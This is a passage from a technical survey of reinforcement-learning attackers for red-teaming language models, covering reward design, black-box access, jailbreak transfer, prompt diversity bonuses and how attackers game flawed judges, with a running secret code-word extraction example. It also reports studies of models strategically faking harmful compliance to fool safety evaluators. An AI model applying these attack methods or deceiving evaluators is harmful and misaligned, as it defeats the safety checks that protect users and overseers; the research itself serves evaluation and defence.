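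The judged searches also used more compute. Both objectives ran for the same number of steps, but each judged step used on average 9.4 times as much compute for GCG and 33.3 times as much for PGD. In the slowest case, a GCG step took 13.2 seconds with the judge and 1.3 seconds with the other objective. Of those 13.2 seconds, judging took 0.6, generating the replies took 3.4, and computing how likely those replies were under each of 512 candidate attacks took 8.9. Anyone trying to reduce compute therefore has more reason to look at the length of the completions than to look for a faster judge.

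In a separate comparison on 50 requests, the team gave the fixed-opening version of GCG ten times its usual number of steps. The attacks that used a judge's reward still did better on Llama 3 for most running times, but their lead is probably overstated because the same judge also scored the comparison.

One variant replaced GCG's gradient-guided changes with random ones and used the judged objective only to choose among the candidates. It beat the standard method, which uses gradients and a fixed opening, by a large margin. It would work without the target's weights, but it would still need the target's log-probabilities for whole completions to choose among candidates.

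### Which probabilities an API would have to return

Some kinds of log-probability access are not enough to compute these rewards. An API might return the probability of each token the target generated, perhaps with a few likely alternatives at each position. The fixed-string reward and the PRBO both need the probability of text that the target didn't generate. If the target replies "I can't share that", the probabilities of those words don't give the probability of "The code word is HERON".

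If an API lists only the most likely next tokens but lets users write the beginning of the target's reply, a trainer can sometimes reconstruct the probability of a specific reply. For a reply that begins "The code", the trainer supplies "The", reads the probability of "code" from the list, then supplies "The code" and continues. This takes one call per token and fails when a token isn't listed. With a list of 20, the trainer would learn only that the missing token is no more likely than the last one listed. Tokens are missing most often with a well-defended target at the start of training, when a dense reward would be most useful.

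Logit-based rewards are also harder to use when the target's reasoning is hidden, because the probabilities of the visible answer depend on that reasoning. To score a different answer after the same reasoning, the trainer would have to resubmit the reasoning or have the provider do the scoring. Neither is possible if the API hides the reasoning and returns probabilities only for the final answer. A judge can still score the visible answer, and averaging its scores over repeated samples estimates the leak rate across all the reasoning the target might do.

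When the behaviour is an action, a black-box reward may not need a language-model judge. *David vs. Goliath* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to train one agent to jailbreak another in an environment where success can be verified. In the code-word case, the target might be an agent with an email tool, and a program could check whether it had sent HERON to an outside address. The program could have bugs, but it wouldn't depend on a judge's interpretation of the reply. A string reward would work poorly here, because the agent might take several steps before sending the email and could phrase the message in many ways.

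### Borrowing probabilities from another model

A trainer who can't read the target's probabilities can train an attacker against an open-weight model and hope that the attacks transfer. Transluce's September 2025 study tried both this and direct black-box training. It covered 48 tasks, compared several forms of reward, and trained some attackers against more than one target at once. Its headline success rates were 78%, 92% and 90% on three closed models that newer ones have since replaced.

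Rates that high show that attackers can succeed without the closed model's probabilities, but not that a likelihood reward is better than a judged one, because transfer also depends on the training target and how similar it is to the closed model. Li and colleagues had much less success when they moved attacks from Llama-3.1 8B to closed models, but their tasks, targets and training were also different.

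*Diffusion LLMs are Natural Adversaries for any LLM* (2025) goes further and uses no information from the target when generating attacks. A diffusion language model starts from noise or a fully masked sequence and fills in the whole text over several rounds, instead of writing from left to right. The method resets the reply to a fixed string in every round, so the model can change only the prompt. The resulting prompt is approximately a sample from $p(x\mid y)$, the distribution over prompts that Li and colleagues trained an attacker to match, except that the probabilities are the diffusion model's. A judge then scores the target's replies to these prompts.

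| Target | GCG | Best-of-N | Diffusion model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi 4 Mini | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 96% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama 3 8B | 70% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama 3 8B, LAT defence | 20% | 6% | 98% |
| Llama 3 8B, circuit breakers | 8% | 77% | 100% |
| Llama 3 8B, MixAT defence | 1% | 2% | 88% |

These figures are shares of goals. Best-of-N tries many random variations of a request and needs only black-box access, but it did better than GCG on every target except the one with the LAT defence. Many attempts, or prompts that resemble natural ones, were evidently more useful than gradients from the target.

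The paper argues that prompts transfer because language models learn from overlapping data, so a given prompt tends to produce similar replies across models. Safety training should shrink the set of prompts that work without eliminating it. If a fraction $\alpha$ of the diffusion model's prompts work on the target, the chance that at least one of $N$ works is $1-(1-\alpha)^N$. With $\alpha$ at 5%, at least one of 50 prompts would work 92% of the time. The 88% to 100% success rates in the table likewise count a goal as achieved if any sampled prompt worked, so a typical prompt may work less often.

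### Better prompts or more replies

*Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) argues that researchers have paid too little attention to how many replies an attack samples from the target. Many early attacks looked for one prompt that reliably worked when the target gave its most likely reply. More recent attacks try many prompts that each succeed less often. The paper treats the number of replies as part of the attack and divides a fixed budget between improving the prompt and sampling more replies to it.

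The best way to divide a budget between optimising the prompt and sampling replies depends on how quickly the prompt improves. Suppose a tester has a budget equal to 1,000 replies from the target, and each optimisation step uses as much of it as 20 replies. The leak rates below are invented.

| Optimisation steps | Leak rate of the prompt | Replies left | Chance of at least one leak |
|---|---|---|---|
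| 0 | 0.1% | 1,000 | 63% |
| 25 | 1% | 500 | 99% |
| 49 | 2% | 20 | 33% |

The most heavily optimised prompt is the best of the three, but it gives the worst result because the tester has almost no budget left to sample from it. A study that reported only the target's most likely reply would probably record all three as failures.

A likelihood reward tends to be better when a pass over a string takes little compute and can replace many samples. A judged reward tends to be better when optimisation steps take a lot of compute and a leak rate of 1% is already enough. With either reward, a judge or a person still has to read the replies, and each extra reply is another chance for a false pass.

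The choice also depends on whether the tester wants to find a failure or estimate how often it occurs. Chowdhury and colleagues used a white-box search that evolved prompts towards a behaviour and a black-box search that generated and tested prompts in bulk. After finding a prompt that worked, they sampled many more replies to estimate how often the behaviour occurred. Some behaviours appeared in 1% of replies and others consistently. If the goal is to find one failure, it can make sense to spend most of the budget on the search, but estimating the failure's rate requires fresh replies that were not used to choose the prompt.

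### Choosing a reward

A fixed-string reward makes sense when the tester is looking for exact wording, such as whether the target will reproduce a particular password or command. It also suits a behaviour with a few predictable wordings, provided the trainer first checks that the target goes on to show the behaviour after the chosen opening. In either case, the trainer needs access to the target's probabilities for supplied text, and the target's answer shouldn't depend on long hidden reasoning.

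Rewarding the attacker based on a judge's score of the target's completions is better when the behaviour can take many forms, the untrained attacker already succeeds occasionally, and the judge's false-pass rate is well below that success rate. The case for a black-box reward is stronger if a program can check the outcome, even when the trainer has the target's weights.

The PRBO is worth the extra effort when the behaviour is rare and hard to express as a fixed string. It needs a proposal whose outputs closely resemble the target's. Experiments by Burzyński and colleagues suggest using it on several related behaviours at once, since their curriculum of weakened targets did better than the PRBO on single hard behaviours.

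A trainer can also start with a likelihood reward, then switch to one based on judged replies from the real target once the attacker regularly gets real leaks.

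## What happens when diversity and natural wording are rewarded too?

Most of the rewards described so far don't fall when the attacker repeats itself, which is why Perez and colleagues' attacker kept asking one kind of question. The Frank-Wolfe method of Li and colleagues is an exception. Suppose one code-word prompt works every time and fifty others work 90% of the time. Shifting probability from any of the fifty to the first raises the expected reward, so the attacker with the highest expected reward writes only that first prompt. Researchers call this narrowing mode collapse.

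The KL penalty limits how much the attacker concentrates on the highest-reward prompts only when its weight, $\beta$, is large. If the reference model finds two prompts equally likely and their rewards differ by 0.1, the ideal attacker is $e^{0.1/\beta}$ times as likely to produce the one with the higher reward. This factor is 1.2 at $\beta=0.5$ and about 22,000 at $\beta=0.01$.

An attacker like this makes a poor test. In *Learning diverse attacks on large language models for robust red-teaming*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024) trained one against Google's Gemma 2B chat model using REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient algorithm. About 98% of its prompts drew toxic replies, but the prompts were almost identical, and none of them worked on nine of ten other models. A developer who taught Gemma to refuse that one prompt would see the success rate fall sharply but learn almost nothing about the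 model's other weaknesses.

Training against several targets may help. According to *PISmith* (2026), the 2025 attacker RL-Hammer does this to relieve sparse reward. Training this way should also lower the reward for a prompt that works on only one target.

### Paying for novelty

Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024), in *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models*, added three terms to the usual objective:

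$$\mathbb{E}\big[R(y)-\lambda_E\log\pi_\theta(x\mid g)+\lambda_1B_{\text{words}}(x)+\lambda_2B_{\text{meaning}}(x)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}.$$

The first addition is an entropy bonus, like the one in Li and colleagues' objective. $B_{\text{words}}$ is the negative of the prompt's Self-BLEU score against all earlier prompts, so it falls when the attacker reuses phrases. $B_{\text{meaning}}$ falls when a prompt is close in meaning to earlier ones. An embedding model turns each prompt into a vector $\phi(x)$, and $B_{\text{meaning}}$ subtracts the cosine similarity between the new vector and the earlier ones, which is 1 for vectors pointing in the same direction.

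With GPT-2 as both attacker and target, the bonuses made the prompts much more varied without lowering the share of toxic replies. Against two models tuned to follow instructions, they also raised that share, probably because the attacker explored more. Raising the KL weight instead increased variety but made fewer attacks succeed, and raising the sampling temperature increased variety far less than the bonuses did. The entropy bonus alone did not change Self-BLEU, so the attacker was still reusing phrases even though its output was more random.

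Hong and colleagues acknowledge that the novelty terms need careful weighting. The table shows what can go wrong in the code-word case. The scores are invented, and the weights are 1 for success, 1 for novelty and 0.5 for fluency.

| Prompt | Success | Novelty | Fluency | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar prompt that always leaks | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 1.30 |
| New prompt that leaks half the time | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1.10 |
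| Polite question about tide tables | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.35 |

The tide-table question scores highest although it elicits nothing. Halving the novelty weight puts the familiar prompt first, which brings back the original problem. No choice of positive weights puts the new leaking prompt first, because it outscores the familiar prompt only when the novelty weight exceeds about 1.67, and at that point the tide-table question already outscores both.

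Lee and colleagues saw something like this when they ran the novelty method against Llama 2 7B. The prompts were very diverse, with an average cosine distance (one minus the cosine similarity) of 0.85, but none of them drew a toxic reply. If every prompt in a batch fails, their rewards differ only in the added terms, so training favors diverse and fluent prompts even though they don't work.

Hong and colleagues had reported 196 successful prompts against the same model, but their published examples make that figure doubtful. In one, the target replies that college football isn't a real activity, and the classifier gives the reply a 51% probability of being toxic. In another, a user asks about being a doctor, the target replies that the user is a language model, and the probability is 94%. Both replies are odd and unhelpful, but hardly toxic. Lee and colleagues used a different classifier,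 Llama Guard, which may not have made these mistakes.

### Sampling in proportion to reward

Lee and colleagues changed what the attacker is supposed to learn. They trained it as a generative flow network (GFlowNet), which aims to write each prompt with a probability proportional to its reward. If only three prompts existed and their rewards were 0.9, 0.6 and 0.5, a perfect GFlowNet would write them 45%, 30% and 25% of the time. Their reward combines the classifier's toxicity probability $s(x,y)$ with the prompt's probability under the reference model:

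$$R(x)=\exp\!\Big(\tfrac1\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y}\big[\log s(x,y)\big]\Big)\cdot\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(x)^{1/\gamma}.$$

A small $\beta$ concentrates the attacker on the most toxic replies, and a small $\gamma$ concentrates it on the most natural prompts. Training then minimises

$$\left(\log\frac{Z\,\pi_\theta(x)}{R(x)}\right)^{2},$$

where $Z$ is a number learned along with the attacker. The loss is zero for every prompt only when $\pi_\theta(x)=R(x)/Z$, which is the proportional sampling they wanted.

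With $\gamma=1$, this target distribution is nearly the same as the ideal one under an ordinary KL penalty. The only difference is that the exponent contains the logarithm of the classifier's score rather than the score itself. The practical advantage therefore probably comes from how the attacker is trained. The GFlowNet loss can use prompts from any source, so the team mixed fresh prompts, some sampled at unusual temperatures, with stored ones from earlier in training. Reusing stored prompts makes the attacker less likely to forget attacks it has already found.

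The fluency term caused a problem because it favours short, ordinary wording. The reference model assigns low probability to long or unusual sentences, including sensible ones. The paper lists three grammatical prompts with almost equal toxicity scores. Two longer ones have fluency terms of −83 and −88, and a shorter one has −26. Since these are logarithms, a perfect GFlowNet would generate the short prompt more than $10^{24}$ times as often as either of the others.

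To reduce the dependence on $\beta$ and $\gamma$, the team added a second stage. They kept every prompt from training that met minimum scores for toxicity and fluency, then went back to the original attacker and fine-tuned it on these prompts, weighting them equally. This took two hours, compared with about 42 for the first stage. The table gives the share of prompts that drew toxic replies when the attacker had trained against Gemma 2B.

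| Attacker | Gemma 2B | Average over ten other models |
|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | 98.5% | 9.1% |
| PPO with novelty bonuses | 0% | 0% |
| GFlowNet | 11.6% | 13.6% |
| GFlowNet, then fine-tuning | 85.2% | 49.7% |
| GPT-2 shown five toxic prompts, no training | 18.3% | 16.7% |

The GFlowNet alone did worse than prompting GPT-2 with examples, so it seems to work better for collecting prompts than as a finished attacker. The variety of the collected prompts also mattered for defence. When the team trained a separate copy of Gemma to refuse each method's attacks, the copy trained on the two-stage attacker's prompts was the most robust to the other RL attackers. None of the other copies could defend against the two-stage attacker. But Llama Guard both supplied the reward and scored all these tests, so its errors could have inflated the figures for any attacker that learned to exploit them.

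Researchers were still developing GFlowNet attackers in 2026, for example in *Generating Attacks for LLMs with GFlowNets* (2026). In *Stable-GFlowNet*, Kwon, Baek and colleagues (2026) report that the method is still prone to instability and mode collapse, and that noisy red-teaming rewards make the collapse worse. They compare prompts in pairs, so they don't need to estimate $Z$, which is the same for both prompts. They also mask noisy rewards and add a fluency stabiliser to stop the attacker from settling on gibberish.

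### Success as a threshold

The fine-tuning stage treats every prompt above the minimum as equally good. Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *DiveR-CT*, built the same idea into reinforcement learning. They argue that a reply scored 0.96 for harm is hardly a better find than one scored 0.83, especially since a person might rank the two the other way round. Their attacker therefore only has to keep the average harm score above a limit, and spends the rest of its effort on novelty. Writing $N(x)$ for the novelty, entropy and KL terms, $u(y)$ for the harm score and $d$ for the limit, a simplified version is

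$$\max_{\theta}\;\min_{\lambda\ge0}\;\mathbb{E}\big[N(x)+\lambda\,(u(y)-d)\big].$$

Like the gibberish penalties in the benchmark by Zheng and colleagues, the weight $\lambda$ adjusts during training. It rises while the average harm score is below the limit. DiveR-CT also sets a limit on gibberish.

DiveR-CT applies its limit to the average success over all prompts, so it still allows many prompts that elicit nothing. In the code-word table, an attacker that wrote the familiar prompt half the time and asked about tide tables the other half would average 0.5 for success. Its average novelty would also be 0.5, compared with 0.4 for the new leaking prompt. Requiring each prompt to succeed at least half the time would rule out the tide tables and make the new leaking prompt the best choice.

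Zhao and colleagues also found a flaw in the earlier bonus for new meanings, which compares each prompt with the whole history. Suppose the attacker has written 10,000 prompts and finds an outlier with an average similarity of 0.1 to them. Repeating the outlier 100 times raises its average similarity only to 0.11, so the repeats still earn nearly the full bonus. DiveR-CT instead compares each prompt with only its $k$ nearest neighbours. With $k=10$, the outlier's similarity reaches 1 after ten repeats and the bonus disappears.

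They report more varied prompts than Hong and colleagues' method produced at matched success rates, and less over-optimisation of the harm classifier. Against safety-trained Llama models, success fell drastically with the earlier method's fixed weights but stayed near the chosen level with the adjustable weight.

### Many goals and repeated attempts

In *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (December 2024), Beutel, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI got much of the variety in their attacks from the attacker's goals. A language model wrote thousands of goals, either from a few examples or by rewriting entries in an existing set of human attacks. Each goal came with a sample attack, which usually didn't work, and a criterion for success. Another model read the target's reply and answered a yes/no question based on that criterion. The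 rule-based reward was the probability this model gave to "yes".

Different goals don't guarantee different tactics, because an attacker can put every request into the same satirical article. The team therefore let the attacker make several attempts at each goal. After each one, it learned whether the attempt had succeeded and got a request for something different. From the second attempt on, it earned a diversity reward,

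$$R_{\text{div}}=1-\max_{t<T}\cos\big(\phi_{\text{style}}(x_t),\,\phi_{\text{style}}(x_T)\big),$$

which depends on the most similar earlier attempt. To get $\phi_{\text{style}}$, the team took each prompt's embedding and removed the directions that the goals in the batch span. What remains should mostly reflect how the attacker asks rather than what it asks for.

The full reward multiplies the terms:

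$$R=R_{\text{success}}\times R_{\text{example}}\times R_{\text{div}}\times R_{\text{length}}.$$

$R_{\text{example}}$ rewards a first attempt for staying close to the sample attack, so that attacks on different goals don't converge. Multiplying the three scores in the earlier table gives 0.04 for the familiar prompt, 0.08 for the new leaking prompt and 0 for the tide-table prompt. The new leaking prompt therefore ranks first, which no weighted sum of the scores could achieve.

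The attackers were about the size of GPT-3.5, and the target was GPT-4 Turbo, so the success rates are weak evidence about current models. The two tasks were eliciting unsafe text and indirect prompt injection, in which the attack is in a web page or a tool's output that the target reads. The table shows averages over ten attempts per goal and three training runs. Style diversity is the average cosine distance after removing the goals.

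| Attacker | Injection: success | Injection: style diversity | Unsafe text: success | Unsafe text: style diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, given the sample attack | 2% | 0.78 | 1% | 0.67 |
| RL on a moderation score only | n/a | n/a | 96% | 0.05 |
| Hong and colleagues' novelty bonuses | n/a | n/a | 69% | 0.21 |
| Per-goal rewards, one attempt | 32% | 0.56 | 89% | 0.31 |
| Several attempts, overall diversity | 42% | 0.50 | 86% | 0.38 |
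| Several attempts, style diversity | 35% | 0.62 | 79% | 0.48 |

The style reward leads to more varied tactics on both tasks, but somewhat less success. Results varied a lot between runs, though, with a standard deviation of 42 percentage points for the novelty bonuses.

The unsafe-text results look worse when success means achieving the assigned goal. The success column counts any reply that OpenAI's moderation classifier flagged. By the goals' own criteria, the attacker with per-goal rewards succeeded 15% of the time, and the two that made several attempts succeeded only 3% of the time. The success reward on this task was the average of the moderation score and the rule-based score, so a reply that was unsafe but unrelated to the goal could still earn half the maximum, and the attackers mostly elicited such replies. In a follow-up with one run per setting, keeping attacks close to the sample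 attack added more variety than the per-goal criteria did. On prompt injection, the rule-based score was the only success reward, so the attackers could not earn it while ignoring the goal.

Later researchers kept the generated criteria. Padmakumar and colleagues, for example, used five questions per goal. Bullwinkel and colleagues also multiplied the parts of their reward together, but assigned the attacker a strategy instead of rewarding it for finding a new one.

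### What a diversity score counts

Beutel and colleagues included the length term in the OpenAI reward because the attacker could raise its diversity score by adding arbitrary text to an attack. The term reduces the reward for long attacks, but it may not have stopped the padding completely. One of the paper's sample attacks, from the attacker with the style reward, is a request for the capital of Australia that ends in a meaningless phrase.

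They also found that the attacks from the novelty-bonus method seemed diverse by their measures but looked fairly uniform to a human reader. An embedding records topic, wording, language and length together, so a change in any of them can increase the distance between two prompts. Prompts that use the same trick on different topics may therefore be farther apart than prompts that use quite different tricks on the same topic.

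A diversity score also means little without a success rate. The untrained attacker had the highest style diversity on both of OpenAI's tasks, and random text would probably score even higher. Hong and colleagues dealt with this by measuring diversity only among prompts whose replies exceeded a toxicity threshold. That helps when the classifier is accurate, but one that makes many unrelated mistakes will count a varied set of harmless exchanges as successes, which raises both the success rate and the diversity score.

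Zheng and colleagues criticise earlier studies for reporting the novelty bonuses recorded during training. An early prompt has few previous prompts to resemble, so its bonus isn't comparable with a later one's. They instead calculate diversity after training, from each prompt's rarity among everything the attacker wrote, and multiply it by toxicity to get a combined score. None of the five published methods scored above 0.5. The team then trained an attacker with their rarity measure as a reward and reported that it had a large lead on the combined score. That lead is weak evidence of a better attacker, because the attacker was trained on part of the score used to rank it.

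### Searching for kinds of query

In *Abstractive Red-Teaming of Language Model Character*, Rahn, Qi and colleagues (2026) use an attacker that writes a description of a category of user queries, such as "The query is in Chinese. The query asks about family roles." They do not score the novelty of individual prompts. They wanted to find failures that ordinary users would run into after release, and a failure that depends on one exact wording may never recur.

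A second model, the query generator, turns each category into $k$ realistic queries. The target answers them, and a reward model scores how badly each answer violates a principle such as "The assistant should not be sexist." The basic category score is the average,

$$R_{\text{mean}}(c)=\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k}r(x_i,y_i).$$

Reinforcement learning changes only the model that writes categories. The query generator, trained on 1.4 million public user queries, stays fixed, so the attacker can't improve its score by polishing a prompt's wording or filling it with odd text. In the code-word case, the category model might learn that requests to translate the preceding conversation often produce leaks, and the generator would then write many different requests of that kind.

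Without another restriction, the search often found queries in which the user openly asked for bad behaviour. The team added a filter model that scores how innocent each query looks, and any query that scored below a threshold got the minimum reward. With the filter, they found that when asked for long-range predictions about technology, Llama 3.1 8B often said AI would rule over humanity. Claude Sonnet 4 reminisced about its childhood in China when asked for an essay about the Spring Festival.

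They compared this reinforcement learning method with random sampling of categories and with a second search method, which repeatedly prompts a strong language model to identify what the highest-scoring queries have in common. Each method could send 102,400 queries to the target. With Llama 3.1 8B as the target and the principle against AI supremacy, the best category scored 2.9 with random sampling, 11.7 with reinforcement learning and 10.9 with the second search. Both searches beat random sampling in all 12 combinations of four targets and three principles in the main comparison. Reinforcement learning scored highest in seven combinations and the second search in five, though the second search needed fewer queries to find good categories.

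These numbers are reward-model scores, not violation rates, and the same reward models guided the searches. The comparison also left out the filter, so it doesn't measure how well the methods find failures on innocent queries. For training, the team used the highest of the 16 scores in each category instead of the average, because this led to categories with better averages. With this choice, one badly misjudged reply out of 16 can determine a category's reward.

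Mode collapse can still happen among the categories. The second search tended to settle quickly on ideas from its first samples, so the team ran 15 separate searches each time and kept the best result. Some categories are very specific. One that led Claude Opus 4.1 to suggest serious crimes requires a question about grey-market car businesses, a minimalist style, a list, exactly ten items and a short description of each. Few real users may ever send a query that meets all five conditions, but dropping the formatting conditions one at a time would show whether the failure depends on them.

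## How can an attacker earn reward without eliciting the behaviour?

Suppose an attacker writes 10,000 prompts to extract the code word, and the target leaks it in 1% of its replies. The judge correctly flags 90% of the leaks and wrongly flags 2% of the harmless replies. That makes 90 real leaks and 198 harmless replies, a precision of 31%. Training then shifts the attacker towards prompts whose harmless replies are wrongly flagged 20% of the time, while the leak rate stays at 1%. The judge now flags 2,070 replies instead of 288, so reward rises about sevenfold with no increase in leaks, and precision falls to 4%.

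If $\alpha$ is the true success rate, $t$ the share of real successes that the judge catches and $f$ the share of failures that it wrongly passes, the reported success rate is

$$P(\text{pass})=t\alpha+f(1-\alpha),$$

as Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, write it. Precision is the first term divided by the sum. The table adds a third attacker, which has learned to cause real leaks.

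| Per 10,000 prompts | Before training | Learned to fool the judge | Learned to cause leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real leaks | 100 | 100 | 2,125 |
| Real leaks passed | 90 | 90 | 1,912 |
| Harmless replies passed | 198 | 1,980 | 158 |
| Reported ASR | 2.9% | 20.7% | 20.7% |
| Judge precision | 31% | 4% | 92% |

A trainer who sees only the reward can't tell the last two attackers apart. Fooling the judge even raises the reward slightly more than causing leaks does. From the starting point in the table, raising the false-pass rate by one percentage point adds 0.99 points to the pass rate, while raising the leak rate by one point adds 0.88, because the judge misses some leaks and would have passed some of the failed attempts anyway.

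Real judges can be worse than the one in this example. The best evaluator in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) counted 3.9% of failed jailbreaks as successes on one dataset and 5.8% on another. The evaluator used for *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) flags 37.9% of safe responses as unsafe.

When a target is well defended, an attacker can also gain reward from more of the judge's flaws. In their mathematics experiments, Lyu and colleagues point out that GRPO reinforces a flawed answer, on average, only if the judge accepts it more often than the other answers in its group. On easy problems, the judges that were easiest to fool already accepted 61% to 67% of answers early in training, so a trick that worked 20% of the time would have done worse than an ordinary attempt. The code-word judge passes only 2.9% of replies before training, so the same trick would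 succeed about seven times as often as an ordinary attempt.

### Empty answers

An attacker can earn reward for an empty reply if the judge only looks for refusals. Such a judge will pass "Of course, I'd be happy to help you with the code word!", even though the reply reveals nothing. In *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) found that high published success rates included many such replies. One earlier paper had claimed 43% success against GPT-4 just by translating requests into Scots Gaelic, but when Souly, Lu and colleagues tried to reproduce this, the replies were mostly vacuous or incoherent.

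Their evaluator, StrongREJECT, asks a language model whether the reply refuses, and how specific and how convincing it is. The last two ratings run from 1 to 5 and are then rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The score is

$$(1-\text{refused})\times\frac{\text{specific}+\text{convincing}}{2}.$$

Under the instructions, a reply with no useful specific information counts as a refusal, so the cheerful reply above should score zero. Compared with human ratings on a 0-to-1 scale, searching for refusal phrases overstated success by 0.48 on average, while StrongREJECT overstated it by 0.01.

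Souly and colleagues also suggest that the replies are empty because attacks that make a model more willing to answer tend to make it less able to. To test this, they applied 37 attacks to Dolphin, a model whose developers had removed its safety training. Dolphin would answer anyway, so a lower score should reflect a loss of ability. The attacks that best stopped safety-trained models from refusing tended to lower both Dolphin's scores and GPT-4o's accuracy on 171 ordinary multiple-choice questions. These are correlations across attacks on models from 2024, and newer targets may handle strange prompts better. But if a judge gives credit for any reply that isn't a refusal, the attacker may learn to write prompts so confusing that the target can neither follow the order to keep the secret nor recall the secret.

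The choice of judge can reverse a ranking of attacks. Nguyen and colleagues tested eight attacks on three open-weight models. Translating requests into less widely used languages ranked first, with a 96.0% success rate, when they counted every reply without a refusal phrase as a success. It ranked last, at 2.7%, when the language model Qwen3-30B judged the replies using StrongREJECT's instructions. They read the 50 final replies from one target and found that 31 only translated the request back into English. Nobody had independently checked Qwen3-30B's accuracy on this task, but these 31 replies are clear failures. *Comparison requires valid measurement* argues that many published conclusions about which attack is stronger rely on measurements with low validity or on rates that aren't comparable.

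### Invented answers

The target may make up an answer, such as "The code word is FALCON" when the real word is different. A judge given only the criterion "the reply tells the user the code word" will probably pass this reply, because it is specific and convincing. StrongREJECT could give it full marks, because it rates whether an answer is convincing rather than whether it's true. A judge given the real word will reject the reply, but with complicated technical requests, the judge may have no correct answer to compare with the reply.

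Some scorers give higher scores to answers with invented details. *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases* (Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy, 2026) studied Skywork-V2-8B, an open-weight reward model that ranked first on a standard benchmark. For questions about plausible but fictitious events, other language models wrote versions of each answer with and without invented details. Skywork scored the versions with invented details 2.5 points higher on average, a gap about as large as its preference for lists in how-to answers. Claude Sonnet 4.5, comparing the same pairs, chose the version with invented details only 16% of the time. Skywork rates the general quality of answers rather than the success of attacks, so this is only indirect evidence about red-teaming judges.

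A target may also give false answers deliberately. In *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs*, Panfilov, Kortukov and colleagues (2025) gave more than 80 models harmful requests and an explicit choice between refusing, complying, and pretending to comply by giving a harmless fake answer. Many models often chose to pretend, while others, such as GPT-5 and Kimi-K2, almost never did. A model's capability did not reliably predict its choice.

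In a second experiment, Panfilov and colleagues told each model to write answers that looked harmful but contained deliberate flaws. They removed the refusals and gave the rest to eight judges, including Llama Guard, the HarmBench classifier, and StrongREJECT running on GPT-5-mini. The fakes fooled all the judges, and more capable models wrote better fakes. The original Llama Guard was fooled least, but they attribute this to the fact that it often misses real harm too.

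The models in this experiment were following instructions to fake answers, so the results show what the judges can miss, but not how often targets fake answers on their own. There is some evidence that they do. Panfilov and colleagues cite Transluce's September 2025 study of trained attackers, which noted that highly capable targets sometimes gave flawed answers that looked compliant. The HarmBench classifier also scored the results of Bullwinkel and colleagues and of Geisler and colleagues, so it would probably have counted any convincing fakes from their targets as successes.

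Faking could also mislead an attack while it is still searching. Panfilov and colleagues told Qwen3-32B to fake its answers and ran a version of GCG against it on 50 requests. As the search continued, refusals disappeared and the HarmBench classifier scored the replies as harmful, but 96% of these apparent successes were fakes.

The 96% comes from a probe, a simple classifier that reads the target's internal activations. The team trained it on pairs of honest and dishonest statements. On three 32-billion-parameter models, it flagged over 99% of the deliberate fakes and fewer than 5% of ordinary answers. The team also tested it on maths problems, where they could check the truth, and it separated correct from deliberately wrong answers well only in the larger models. The probe needs access to the target's weights, so a black-box tester can't use it.

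In the code-word case, an operator could tell the target to offer FALCON as a decoy. An attacker that learned to elicit FALCON every time would get the maximum reward for all eight prompts in a group. Every advantage would then be zero, so the reward would no longer train the attacker to elicit HERON.

### A real fault, but the wrong one

The target might keep the code word secret but insult the user or reveal another part of its hidden instructions. The attacker earns off-target credit if a judge counts this fault as a success even though the reply reveals nothing about HERON. The developer may well want to know about the insult, but it isn't evidence of a leak. OpenAI's attackers with several attempts per goal earned much of their reward this way.

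*Reward Integrity in Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for LLM Guardrail Red-Teaming*, by a team at the Commonwealth Bank of Australia, examined this kind of error in a red-teaming system for financial services. The system trains an attacker against guardrails, which check whether a model's incoming and outgoing messages comply with a company's policies. In each round, the system picks four goals, and the attacker writes 12 attacks for each. The target responds, and a scorer returns a compliance score $c$ between 0 and 1. The attacker's reward is $1-c$, and any $c$ below 0.25 counts as a break. The system then removes near-duplicate attacks and updates the attacker once. The reported runs lasted 50 rounds.

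The update is similar to GRPO, but it divides each reward's difference from the group mean by the group's standard deviation plus 0.1. This reduces the weight of very small rewards. If one attack out of 12 earns 1 and the others earn nothing, its advantage is about 2.4. If that attack earns only 0.05, its advantage is about 0.4, whereas ordinary GRPO would give it more than 3 in both cases. A judge's minor scoring errors therefore have less influence, but a harmless reply that wrongly earns the full reward still affects training as much as one that shows the behaviour.

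For policy goals, the scorer receives the specific goal and its success criterion, and is supposed to reject breaks that come from an unrelated fault. The team found 274 cases where Claude Opus 4.8 credited a break but its written reasons suggested that the fault might not match the goal. A team member read the goal, criterion and reply in each case, and concluded that the attacker had not achieved the goal in any of them.

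An alternative scorer, TypeSafe Jev, rejected 223 (81%) of the same 274 cases but still credited the other 51. Jev is a decision model, which estimates whether a reply breaches the policy without writing out an assessment.

Jev rejected 81% of the 274 known errors, but only 33.5% of all the breaks that Opus had credited on logged attacks. A scorer that rejected everything would have rejected all 274, but the difference between Jev's two rates suggests that it wasn't just being strict. Some of the breaks in that 33.5% may have been real, though, and nobody checked how many. Replacing Opus with Jev could therefore remove much of the false reward and some of the real reward too.

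The 274 cases also can't show how common off-target credit is, because the team selected them for looking suspicious. Only one person reviewed them, so it is unclear whether another reviewer would have agreed. The team didn't retrain an attacker with Jev as the scorer, so the effect on what an attacker learns is unknown.

Training a new judge to copy the old one wouldn't necessarily help. The team fine-tuned a small model called Laya on Opus's verdicts, which raised its agreement with Opus from 52.7% to 92.3%. Some of those verdicts may have given off-target credit, and Laya would have learned to do the same. The team didn't test Laya on the 274 cases.

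False wins can also affect later rounds. The system makes less specific goals available as the attacker wins more often, so false wins can introduce those goals too early. The team also warns that a goal that earns off-target reward may come up again.

### Leaving out the hard part

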